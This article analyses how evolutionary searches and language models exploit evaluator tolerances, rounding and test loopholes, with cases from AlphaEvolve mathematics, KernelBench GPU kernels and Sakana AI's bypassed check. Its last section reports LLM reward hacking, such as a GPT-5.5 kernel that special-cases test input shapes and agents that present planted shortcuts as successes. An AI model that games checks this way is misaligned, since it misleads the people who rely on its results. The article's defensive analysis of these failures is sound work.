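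In another experiment, the evaluator had the right values at the sampled points but joined them up wrongly. If a large network of nodes and links contains a given share of all possible links, it must contain at least a certain share of all possible triangles, and mathematicians know this minimum exactly. Georgiev and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover the curve of these minimums. They asked it for 100 networks, plotted each one's share of triangles against its share of links, and joined the 100 points with straight lines. The score was the area under the lines, with smaller areas scoring better.

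AlphaEvolve soon achieved an area smaller than that under the true curve, which should have been impossible. The true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve had chosen its points to cut off as much of these bulges as it could.

The remedy was to assume the worst between the points. Removing links cannot add triangles, so the minimum can't be higher to the left of a known point. To the right, it can rise by at most three times the increase in links. The evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, and measured the area beneath all of these lines. Here is the difference for two of the points on the true curve, where the share of links is 1/2 and 2/3:

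| | Share of triangles when the share of links is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Straight line between the two points | 0.133 |
| True minimum | 0.142 |
| Worst-case bound | 0.222 |

The worst-case bound is less accurate here than the straight line, but its error never makes a solution score better than it should. A search can lower the bound only by supplying more or better points. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

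### Exact arithmetic and worst-case scoring

Tao recommends exact or interval arithmetic in place of floating point, and conservative worst-case bounds wherever a measurement is uncertain. Exact arithmetic stores 0.7 as the fraction 7/10, so 7/10 − 3/10 is exactly 4/10 and the touching circles pass a check with zero tolerance. Interval arithmetic, which Keijzer used to reject formulas that might divide by zero, can prove that a distance is large enough even when it involves an irrational square root.

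Exact arithmetic is slow because multiplying two 50-digit numbers gives a 100-digit number, and the digits keep accumulating. This slowness is a serious drawback for a program that has to test millions of constructions in 100 seconds. For one problem about functions and their frequencies, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that used fractions.

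A natural compromise is to search with the fast evaluator and check only the best results with the slow one. If these checks happen only at the end, the whole population may already consist of exploits, as happened with Feldt's brake programs. Checking each new best result as it appears would stop an exploit from becoming the starting point for later searches.

It can be simpler to limit the search to constructions that the evaluator can measure exactly. For the overlap problem, Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. The integral is then a sum. The overlap between such a function and a shifted copy changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so its lowest value must occur at one of those shifts, and the evaluator only has to check a short list of them.

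Restricting a search to numbers that can be checked exactly can exclude good answers. Georgiev and colleagues restricted points to whole-number coordinates, and lines to slopes and intercepts that are fractions, to count how often the points lie on the lines. Some arrangements of points and lines can't exist under these restrictions, so this search could not have found them.

A checker can also use its tolerance in the opposite direction, to reject any doubtful case. In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for points in the plane among which no k form a convex polygon. Rounding could make three points that are almost in a line appear to bend the wrong way, so the evaluator gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three formed too small a triangle. AlphaEvolve produced neither a real nor a false counterexample to the long-standing conjecture it was testing.

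A similar precaution helped with the problem of arranging seven infinitely long cylinders so that they all touch one another. The standard formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them. When the lines are nearly parallel, the formula divides one tiny number by another, and rounding errors can dominate the result. Georgiev and colleagues prevented AlphaEvolve from exploiting this by requiring all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100.

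Worst-case scoring worked well for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions. An evaluator that checked only those positions could accept a sofa that passed through a wall while moving from one position to the next. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole path. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, AlphaEvolve found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81. The best estimate of its volume is 1.84, so the worst-case score is about 0.03 lower, but it still exceeds the estimated volumes of two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

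A careful evaluator can also make the search easier to set up. For some integrals, Tao and colleagues let AlphaEvolve choose its own grid, which saved them from working out a suitable one. This was safe because the score accounted for the largest error the grid could cause. With an ordinary numerical integrator, AlphaEvolve could have raised its score by choosing the grid with the most favourable error.

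These precautions matter most in a search for a counterexample, because one invalid construction could appear to refute a true statement. Tao says in Google DeepMind (2026) that mathematicians can now use such tools to quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples.

### Packing 26 circles into a square

Small tolerances matter even without a dramatic exploit when competing results are close together. A popular test for AlphaEvolve and its successors is to place 26 circles of any size in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

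Suppose an evaluator lets each circle extend past a side by up to d and lets each pair overlap by up to d. Starting from any valid packing, a program can add d/2 to every radius. Circles that touched now overlap by d, and circles that touched a side now extend past it by d/2. All of them pass, and the sum has increased by

26 × d/2 = 13d

The sides still have d/2 of unused tolerance. The program can use it by first enlarging the whole packing to fit a square with sides of 1 + d, which adds another 2.6d, for a total gain of about 15.6d. The tolerance can't add more than this to the true maximum, because taking d/2 off every radius turns any accepted arrangement into a valid packing of the larger square.

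The tolerance is looser if the evaluator compares squared distances, as many programs do to avoid square roots. The average radius is about 0.1, so the centres of two touching circles are typically 0.2 apart. At that distance, an error of d in the squared distance corresponds to an overlap of about 2.5d.

These are some reported sums:

| Packing | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's result, as quoted in *CodeEvolve* | 2.635862756 |
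| Published packing mentioned in *EvoDuet* | about 2.635977 |
| Best known packing, checked exactly by Agarwal | 2.635983085 |

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind as AlphaEvolve, and used AlphaEvolve's figure as the target to beat. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web while it works on a problem, and the figure comes from one of its search queries. The gap between the first and last packings is 0.00012, and the gap between the last two is only about 0.000006. Those gaps are small enough for a modest tolerance to change the ranking:

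| Tolerance d | Possible gain in the sum | Could lift the AlphaEvolve packing above the best known | Could lift the *EvoDuet* packing above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00016 | yes | yes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000016 | no | yes |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000016 | no | no |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000000016 | no | no |

This does not mean that any of the three sums benefited from a tolerance. AlphaEvolve's margin over earlier work was also larger than these gaps, since the first published version improved the third decimal place. Georgiev and colleagues explain that they had truncated the numbers in that version, others then refined it, and a short further run of AlphaEvolve beat those refinements. The tolerance matters more as the gains get smaller, and they think further gains depend largely on how much computing people are willing to use.

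Descriptions of the task tend to leave out the checker's tolerance. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt for ShinkaEvolve, another successor to AlphaEvolve. In that prompt, no two circles may overlap, and the score is the sum of the radii divided by 2.635. On that scale, AlphaEvolve's packing scores 1.00033 and the best known one 1.00037. *Escher-Loop* (2026), which describes a related system, states the rules as exact inequalities. A floating-point evaluator cannot apply such rules exactly, so scores that differ only in the sixth decimal place are comparable only if every packing passed the same strict check.

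Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, carried out a check of this kind. The packing lists the position and radius of every circle to 50 decimal places, and the program treats each number as an exact fraction. It tests four sides for each of 26 circles and all 325 pairs, 429 inequalities in total, with no rounding and no tolerance. To avoid square roots, it checks that

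(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² − (rᵢ + rⱼ)² ≥ 0

for each pair. All 429 inequalities hold, so a sum of 2.635983084917… is certainly possible.

Agarwal also proved, partly with interval arithmetic, that no packing can have a sum above 2.7170. An evaluator could therefore flag any higher score as an error, just as the impossible area in the triangle experiment exposed the fault there. This check would catch only large errors. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ raises the best known sum to about 2.6360, which is still far below the limit.

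### Repairing near-valid constructions

A tiny error in a circle packing hardly matters, because it can be removed afterwards. Subtracting the tolerance d from every radius makes any accepted arrangement valid, since each pair of circles overlaps by at most d and each circle crosses a side by at most d. This reduces the sum of the radii by 26d. If d is 10⁻⁹, the loss is 0.000000026, which is negligible unless two records are extremely close.

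This kind of repair can erase a packing's whole lead if the lead came from the tolerance. A search that gained 15.6d from the tolerance would, after the repair, score below the packing it started from. For a fair comparison, researchers should therefore repair each packing before ranking it.

The method works because the circles can shrink. In the "kissing" problem, the task is to fit as many spheres as possible around a central sphere of the same size, with all of them touching it and none overlapping. If two spheres overlap slightly, neither can shrink, and moving one may push it into a third. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the total overlap in such searches had to be below roughly 10⁻²⁰ before they could prove that a valid arrangement existed nearby. Ordinary 64-bit numbers cannot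 measure so small an overlap between spheres of radius 1, so this check needs more digits.

Conditions that require exact equality are harder still. Suppose an evaluator accepts x as a solution of an equation if the two sides agree to within 10⁻⁸. For x² = 2 it accepts 1.414213562, and a true solution lies nearby, because x² is slightly below 2 at that value and above 2 at 1.414213563. For x² = −10⁻¹⁰ it accepts 0, although no real number solves the equation. Both errors are tiny, so their size does not show which candidate can be repaired.

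Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations can hint at whether small errors can be corrected. Seven touching cylinders have 22 unknowns and 21 equations, which leaves some freedom to correct them. AlphaEvolve reduced the sum of the squared errors to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, so no distance was wrong by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹². Other mathematicians had already proved that seven such cylinders exist. Eight cylinders have 26 unknowns and 28 equations, and AlphaEvolve could not get the sum below 0.003.

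A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set if its total error was below 10⁻⁸, but that total is a sum of squares, so one of the underlying sums could be wrong by as much as 10⁻⁴. AlphaEvolve found six sets that improved on the published ones. Georgiev and colleagues call them high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to prove that exact designs exist nearby.

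The polygon problem has more equations than unknowns. A polygon with N vertices has 2N coordinates, but moving, turning or resizing it makes no difference, which leaves 2N − 4 adjustable quantities. Requiring four equal distances at each vertex gives three equations per vertex, or 3N in total. This does not prove that a solution is impossible, because requiring three equal distances also gives more equations than unknowns, 2N against 2N − 4, and such polygons exist. But it does mean that a polygon with tiny errors is weak evidence of an exact solution nearby. For the 12-point polygon, the obvious way to reduce the errors is to move the points in each row closer together. The errors then reach zero only when each row becomes a single point, which leaves a triangle, where each vertex has only two others instead of the four required.

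## GPU programs evolved against a test of approximate equality

Exact fractions can settle whether two circles overlap, but programs for graphics processors (GPUs) rarely have an exact test of correctness. Neural networks run on GPUs as a series of small programs called kernels, each of which performs an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Researchers usually check a new kernel by comparing its output with that of an existing program, which also has rounding errors.

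*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, roughly estimates that optimised GPU kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. Several groups have therefore used language models to write kernels, and some have evolved them much as AlphaEvolve evolves programs.

### The task and its tolerance

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 250 tasks that most of this work uses. Each task gives a reference program written with PyTorch, and the language model has to write a faster replacement. The evaluator runs both programs on five random inputs and compares the outputs. If they match, it times both programs. A replacement that takes 1 millisecond when the reference takes 2 has a speedup of 2.

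Accuracy counts only as a pass or a fail, while more speed always raises the score. The search therefore favors programs that give up accuracy for speed, as long as they still pass.

The evaluator cannot require identical outputs, because kernels add numbers in different orders and so round differently. In one task, each output is the sum of 131,072 products of random numbers. A typical output has a magnitude of a few hundred, and a kernel that adds the products one by one in 32-bit arithmetic is typically off by one or two thousandths.

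KernelBench therefore uses a PyTorch function that accepts a kernel if every output satisfies

|r − y| ≤ A + R × |y|

where r is the reference's value, y is the new kernel's value, A is the absolute tolerance and R is the relative tolerance. With both tolerances at 0.01, as in early versions, the test works like this:

| Reference value | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 to 101.0 |
| 1 | 0.980 to 1.020 |
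| 0.005 | −0.005 to 0.015 |

An infinite y would make both sides of the formula infinite, so the inequality would hold. PyTorch's function prevents this by also requiring the difference to be finite.

### Kernels that pass without doing the work

The last row of the table includes zero. If every reference output lies within 0.01 of zero, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass, and it can be very fast because it calculates nothing.

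Softmax is an operation that turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. If the row has 393,216 entries, the average fraction is about 0.0000025, which is 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, checked 60 KernelBench tasks for this weakness. By then the benchmark's tolerances were 0.0001 for 32-bit kernels and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Zeros passed on four tasks:

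| Task | Largest output | Zeros pass at 0.0001 | Zeros pass at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.000040 | yes | yes |
| Minimum reduction | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

Two of Agarwal and colleagues' own softmax kernels had passed the test with wrong outputs. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 entries, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The individual values were still only about 0.001, so the kernel passed, with a speedup of 1.741, and they considered it their best result for two days. The other had a speedup of 283. It wrote only 0.3% of the output, and its rows added up to 0.0026. Both figures fit a kernel that handled only 1,024 entries in each row, or 1/384 of them.

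Language models wrote both kernels without an evolutionary search or any selection for speed, so these exploits can arise by accident. A search that selects for speed would probably keep them.

Testing on more random inputs would not have helped, because softmax gives tiny outputs for all of them. Ouyang and colleagues had compared testing 100 kernels on 5 inputs with testing them on 100, and no kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others.

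METR had pointed out the problem in February 2025. It removed 45 of the 250 tasks, including those whose outputs all lay within 0.01 of zero, because rounding errors were likely to dominate the comparison. METR's search was close to evolutionary, since it ran eight attempts at a time and started each new one from an earlier attempt sampled according to speedup. After inspecting the results, METR also discarded one implausibly fast kernel, but that kernel had probably picked up the reference's answer from reused memory.

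### Sixteen bits instead of thirty-two

A kernel can also run faster by calculating in 16 bits where the reference uses 32. A 16-bit number takes half as long to move through memory, and recent GPUs have circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply matrices of such numbers quickly. Rounding a number of ordinary size to 16 bits changes it by at most about 0.05%, far less than a relative tolerance of 1%.

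Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* documents a search that did this. It was evolutionary in all but name. In each round, language models proposed ideas and wrote several kernels for each, and the fastest kernels became the starting points for the next round. For one convolution, an operation that slides small filters over an image, the 32-bit reference took 1.41 milliseconds. These are some of the steps:

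| Round | Change | Time (ms) | Speed relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First working kernel | 7.02 | 20% |
| 2 | 16-bit multiplication on Tensor Cores | 3.46 | 41% |
| 10 | Reuse of stored index calculations | 1.07 | 134% |
| 11 | Removal of the "hi/lo" split | 1.21 | 117% |
| 13 | Wider writes to fast memory | 0.795 | 180% |

A hi/lo split normally stores each number as two 16-bit parts, so that the second keeps digits the first has lost. The model proposed removing the split "if the resulting accuracy is acceptable", and only the test's tolerance determined what was acceptable.

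Rounding to 16 bits should cause errors well within that tolerance. Each output of the convolution is a sum of 363 products. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the filters have PyTorch's usual starting values, the outputs are typically about 0.6 in size, and rounding the factors to 16 bits typically changes them by about 0.00016. The largest error among the 29 million outputs should be about 0.001, a tenth of the absolute tolerance.

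It is unclear how much of the speedup came from the lower precision. Round 2 cut the time by more than half, but it also reorganised the convolution as a matrix multiplication. On a different task, where the reference also used 16 bits, the search's best matrix multiplication ran at only 52% of PyTorch's speed.

### Is lower precision cheating?

Stanford Scaling Intelligence was open about this, and stated that lower precision was valid given the tolerance of 0.01. It also noted that 32-bit arithmetic has become less common in machine learning. Turing, a company with its own kernel benchmark, instead requires that speedups not come from reduced precision, cached outputs or weaknesses in the test code.

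Whether a 16-bit kernel is good engineering or an exploit depends on the accuracy the user needs. If the user accepts errors of 1%, the kernel does what the user wants, just as Foerster's network was designed to use rounding. But if the user needs 32-bit accuracy, and the tolerance was meant only to allow for reordered sums, the kernel passes because the test is too loose. KernelBench's original task left the required accuracy unclear, because it supplied a 32-bit reference but a tolerance loose enough for 16-bit arithmetic.

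Even a user who accepts the error can be misled about the speedup. PyTorch has a setting that makes 32-bit matrix multiplications use TF32, a faster format with the range of 32-bit numbers but only about as many digits as the 16-bit format. A kernel that only switches the setting on will look much faster than a reference that leaves it off.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore turned the setting on for the reference too and added harder correctness tests. They asked seven language models for five kernels per task and kept the fastest correct one, with no evolutionary search. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43 under the usual rules and 0.88 under the new ones, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

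Most of the drop came from the fairer reference, which reduced the average on tasks that combine several operations from 1.67 to 0.88. The harder tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the same group of tasks in a 16-bit format throughout, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63. This suggests that its kernels can be faster for legitimate reasons, and that a fair comparison needs the same precision on both sides.

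### Sakana AI's evolutionary search

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, released the best-known evolutionary system for kernels in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model first translates the reference into a working kernel. In each later round, several models receive up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and propose four new ones. Some prompts instruct the models to combine earlier kernels. The evaluator times the kernels that pass the tolerance test, and these can become parents. The search produced 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 passed.

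Sakana AI advertised speedups of up to 381 times. Within days, an outside user found that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). They exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, not an error in its arithmetic. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes a statement in which the company apologised and promised a revision. The version of the paper that acknowledges the exploit gives a median speedup of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks, and 1.52 times over the 186 on which the system at least matched PyTorch.

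That version still used every KernelBench task, including the near-zero ones, although METR had published its filter six days before the paper's date. A few false results have little effect on a median, so the median of 1.34 is probably more reliable than any of the large individual speedups.

Other researchers have since treated Sakana AI's kernels with caution. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an audit in which a language model wrote extra tests for KernelBench's simplest tasks and people checked them. The tests showed that the benchmark had overestimated the proportion of correct kernels by 31%. The audit looked for several kinds of flaw, including kernels that failed on differently shaped inputs, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors the tolerance had hidden. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a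 Domain-Specific Language* (2026) leaves out of its comparison any Sakana AI kernel that fails a review for gaming.

Sakana AI's researchers also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran an improved evolutionary search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered compromised.

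Numerical exploits probably explain only a small part of that drop. Of the 88 tasks on their list, nine had outputs within 0.01 of zero, while in most the reference did unnecessary work. The two "cheating" kernels that Lange and colleagues print both give the right answers. One multiplies by a diagonal matrix but skips the zeros that the reference processes, and is 51 times as fast. The other replaces the softmax of a single number with 1, which it always equals.

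Language models working without selection produced the clearest near-zero kernels, while a search that repeatedly selected the fastest kernels produced the other numerical exploit, the lower-precision convolution.

### What stricter tests catch and what they wrongly reject

No single tolerance works for every task, so tightening it is not a complete remedy. The table shows the results of three tests on four kernels. Those for the last two kernels are estimates based on the likely size of their rounding errors.

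| Kernel | Both tolerances 0.01 | Both tolerances 0.0001 | Overall error below 2% of the output's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of softmax | passes | passes | fails |
| Softmax in chunks of 1,024 | passes | fails | fails |
| Convolution in 16 bits | passes | fails | passes |
| Correct 32-bit sums of 131,072 products, added in order | passes | fails | passes |

The tighter tolerance accepts the zeros and rejects the correct sums. That task has 65,536 outputs, and about 430 of them should fall within 3 of zero because large positive and negative products cancel. The rounding errors do not cancel in the same way, so the error in these outputs is still about 0.001, while the test allows at most 0.0004.

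Some systems have tightened the tolerance anyway. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another evolutionary system, reduced it from 0.01 to 0.0001 and states that this matches the precision of 16-bit numbers. But 16-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so storing a correct answer in that format could make it fail the test. The robust-kbench search used an even stricter tolerance of 0.00001.

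Changing the inputs exposes other shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero, but a ReLU kernel written by GPT-5.5 returned its input unchanged. It failed on the negated inputs but had passed the original test, with a speedup of 374, because none of the original inputs was negative.

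These changes do little about near-zero outputs. Softmax outputs over a very long row stay tiny for all four sets of inputs, and multiplying the inputs by 0.01 makes many other outputs smaller, so a kernel that returns zeros passes more easily. The method can also reject a kernel for relying on a true property of the user's data. For instance, a kernel whose inputs are probabilities doesn't need to handle negative numbers. The reference produced invalid results or errors in 2 of 1,000 combinations of task and input, and Zhang and colleagues dropped those.

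If a kernel and its reference program both use 32 bits, a correct kernel can fail because of the reference's rounding errors. A more precise reference removes this source of disagreement. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, calculated the reference in 64 bits, varied the inputs, and set a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. The method caught all nine kernels with deliberately planted errors and passed all 15 correct ones. The trial was small and involved no search, so it does not show how well the method would work on kernels selected to pass. Someone must also choose each tolerance, and a tolerance that suits a short sum may reject a correct kernel on a much longer sum.

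Agarwal and colleagues measure errors relative to the size of the whole output, as in the last column of the table. An output of all zeros then has an error of 100%, however small the correct answers are. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote and, where possible, a known property such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Each of these checks alone catches both of their false softmax kernels. However, the relative test does not catch lower precision, and it could miss large errors in entries much smaller than the rest.

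Relative errors are also easy to miscalculate. An earlier version of their check divided by numbers as small as 10⁻¹², which made three correct convolutions appear wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. Zhang and colleagues excluded three other KernelBench tasks in which the correct output is always zero, so the relative error of a correct kernel is zero divided by zero.

Some researchers have changed the tasks instead. METR's filter removes tasks with near-zero outputs, but softmax is a standard part of language models, so a benchmark without it is less realistic. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a revision that repaired such tasks where possible, for example by removing steps that shrank the outputs. The revision also enlarged many tasks to make their timings more reliable, which makes the problem worse for softmax because longer rows have smaller outputs.

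The revision also compares each kernel's time with the shortest time possible on the hardware. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100 GPU takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, so any shorter time is suspicious. This check could catch a kernel that writes zeros without reading its input, because such a kernel skips about half of the necessary memory traffic. It would not catch the chunked softmax, which reads all of its input and writes all of its output.

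Agarwal and colleagues knew about the problem, but when they wrote 12 tasks of their own, the largest output in one of them was still only 0.0125, barely above the tolerance of 0.01. After they rescaled that task's starting values, the largest output in every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

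## What the cases show about optimisers and evaluators

In each of the five cases, the score depended on how a machine did arithmetic or on how much error the test allowed. Only the brake simulator contained a plain mistake.

| Case | Where the fault lay | Mistake, rule or tolerance | Did the designers want it used? | How people noticed | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
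| Aircraft brake programs | The simulator's handling of NaN (overflow in the 2018 version) | Mistake | No | Near-perfect scores came too soon | Reject any landing that produces NaN or infinity |
| Evolved formulas | Division near zero, with errors measured only at training points | Agreed rule for division by zero | The rule, yes; the spikes, no | Huge errors on new test points | Interval arithmetic over the full range of inputs |
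| Linear neural networks | Rounding of tiny numbers to zero | Known software setting | Yes | Foerster planned it | Run the network again with subnormal numbers on |
| Mathematical constructions | Tolerances, and gaps between sampled points | Mostly chosen tolerances and approximations | No | Some scores were better than theory allows | Exact arithmetic and worst-case bounds |
| GPU kernels | A tolerance larger than the correct outputs, or loose enough for 16-bit arithmetic | Chosen tolerance | Zeros, no; 16 bits, disputed | Researchers compared the tolerance with the outputs | Measure error relative to the whole output |

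People noticed the unwanted exploits by using knowledge that was not in the evaluator, since no crash or error message revealed them. For example, Feldt expected the problem to be hard, and mathematicians knew the smallest possible area under a curve. An exploit with a believable score can go unnoticed for longer, as the chunked softmax kernel did.

### Why a search finds rare faults

Each of Feldt's 80 runs simulated five million landings (1,000 programs × 200 generations × 25 landings), which makes 400 million in all.

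Suppose one program in 10,000 triggers a fault in the simulator. A developer who tries 20 programs by hand has a 0.2% chance of seeing it. A search that scores 1,000 new programs per generation has a 63% chance of producing such a program within ten generations. Over a run of 200 generations, it would produce about 20 of them, even if the fault did not improve their scores.

This estimate treats the programs as independent random draws, but real candidates are related. A search may therefore never come near some faults, and may reach others quickly because each small step towards them improves the score.

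Evolved candidates also do things that no user would think of trying. An evolutionary algorithm found a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert that the game's developers did not know about, even after decades of play. According to Lehman and colleagues, the bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times, but this overflow did not produce the points. Lehman and colleagues also describe Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which gained speed from errors in how the simulator integrated their motion, and a tic-tac-toe player that won by making its opponents run out of memory.

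Physics simulators have plenty of faults to find. *PhyFu* (2023) describes a tool that tested four modern simulators, with 10,000 inputs for each of eight combinations of simulator and scene. In about 20 days it found 5,932 inputs (about 7%) that gave wrong results without a crash, and just over 20 that caused a crash. Its developers designed it to look for errors, and many of the inputs may share a cause, so an ordinary search would probably run into faults less often.

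Systems that use language models need fewer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* states that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from a language model, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions. But if a thousand AlphaEvolve programs each try a million constructions, they still test the scoring code a billion times.

### How selection spreads an exploit

Feldt's tournaments had five entrants. Let p be the share of the population that has an exploit. The chance that none of the five entrants has it is (1 − p)⁵. If a candidate with the exploit always wins, and its children inherit the exploit intact, the share in the next round is

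1 − (1 − p)⁵

Starting from a single candidate in a population of 1,000, the expected share grows like this:

| Round | Share with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 11.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% |
| 5 | 95.6% |
| 6 | over 99.9% |

Luck matters mainly at the start, when the first candidate with the exploit has about a 0.7% chance of being left out of all 1,000 first-round tournaments. If that happens, the exploit disappears until it arises in another candidate.

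The assumption that children inherit the exploit intact is more doubtful. In some of Feldt's settings, the probability of mutation was 0.6. If every mutation destroyed the exploit and nothing else did, 40% of the children would keep it. The share of the population with the exploit would still double each round at first, but level off at about 36%. If fewer than one child in five kept the exploit, it would tend to die out.

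Feldt's statement that all the programs soon used the fault fits the faster calculation. It suggests that the exploit still worked after most changes to the rest of the program, or that many programs reached it independently.

### Does a search optimise the task?

Selection uses only the computed scores, so a candidate that scores well because of a fault leaves as many children as one that gets the same score by doing the task. The candidate doesn't need to intend anything or contain any information about the fault. This is why people often say that an optimiser targets the evaluator as implemented rather than the task as intended.

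One way to test this claim is to change the code and keep the task the same. Feldt's repair came close to doing this. It changed the simulator but not the braking requirements, and a task that had looked easy became hard. If the search had been directed at braking itself, the repair should have made little difference.

Lehman and colleagues describe an even clearer example from GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution. The evaluator compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. Because of how the evaluator was written, it then gave every candidate a perfect score, even though the others had not changed.

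Optimisers do not always exploit faults in their evaluators. A search can use a fault only if its mutations produce a candidate that triggers it, and selection favours that candidate only if it outscores those that do the task. AlphaEvolve's program for stacking blocks referred to the tolerance by name but did not exploit it. Overflow was common in Langdon's disturbed integer programs but usually had no effect on their answers. The evidence supports only the claim that selection favours high scores whether or not the candidate does the task. Evolution still finds real solutions to many problems, because doing the task is often the easiest way to get a high score.

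### A bug or a badly stated goal?

Google DeepMind (2020) attributes specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A sceptic could answer that numerical exploits are ordinary software bugs and have little to do with the difficulty of saying what one wants. Feldt knew what good braking was and wrote sensible penalties for bad braking, but the simulator miscalculated the landings. The exploit disappeared once Feldt fixed the code.

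Lehman and colleagues list the brake controller under "unintended debugging", separately from the "misspecified fitness functions", which supports the sceptic's view.

Three of the other exploits would still work if the evaluator's arithmetic were exact. A formula with a spike between its training points would still fit those points. The 12-point polygon would still pass because its distances differ by less than the tolerance. A softmax kernel that returns zeros would also pass, since every correct output is within 0.01 of zero. In these cases the evaluator applied the stated test correctly, but the test did not describe what the researchers wanted. The brake exploit would fail, because exact arithmetic has no NaN. The sceptic's argument therefore applies to the most famous numerical exploit but not to most of the others.

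The line between a misspecified fitness function and a simulator fault is not sharp. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. The physicists patched the model, but the next result broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a misspecified fitness function, though it could equally count as a simulator fault.

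That outcome also weakens the comparison with a payroll program. A search continues after each repair and may find the remaining faults, whereas payroll data does not change to exploit the next bug. Feldt seems to have needed only one repair, and Punch's colleagues gave up after two failures, so it is hard to predict how many repairs a project will need.

The brake controller therefore shows that a sensible goal does not help if the code computes something else. It is a poor example of how hard it is to state a goal.

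### Language models that can read the evaluator

Feldt's programs changed at random, so they could trigger a fault only by chance. A language model that can read the scoring code might detect a weakness and write a program that exploits it on the first attempt.

The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged looks like an example. Zhang and colleagues show that GPT-5.5 made it do this only when the input had the test's exact dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, and had the program run a proper ReLU kernel for any other shape. Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce this. Zhang and colleagues call it deliberate, but they infer this from the code, and programmers often write special versions for particular sizes. The shortcut also gave the right answers on the test's inputs.

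Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve have seen similar behaviour. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 of them for three months as they set up more than 2,300 experiments. "Reward hacking", the usual machine-learning term for exploiting the score, was a frequent failure. One evolved program created a new type of list and redefined its length. A language model checked the set-up for known loopholes before each run and caught many, but exploits still commonly emerged during the runs.

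A language model can also describe what it is doing, which gives researchers evidence they cannot get from a randomly mutated program. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two automatic judges had labelled as reward hacking. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent's writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid. In 291 of those, the agent recognised the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. Another language model classified the writing, and an agent's explanation may not reveal why it acted as it did. Even so, many of these agents had information that could have led them to avoid the shortcut.

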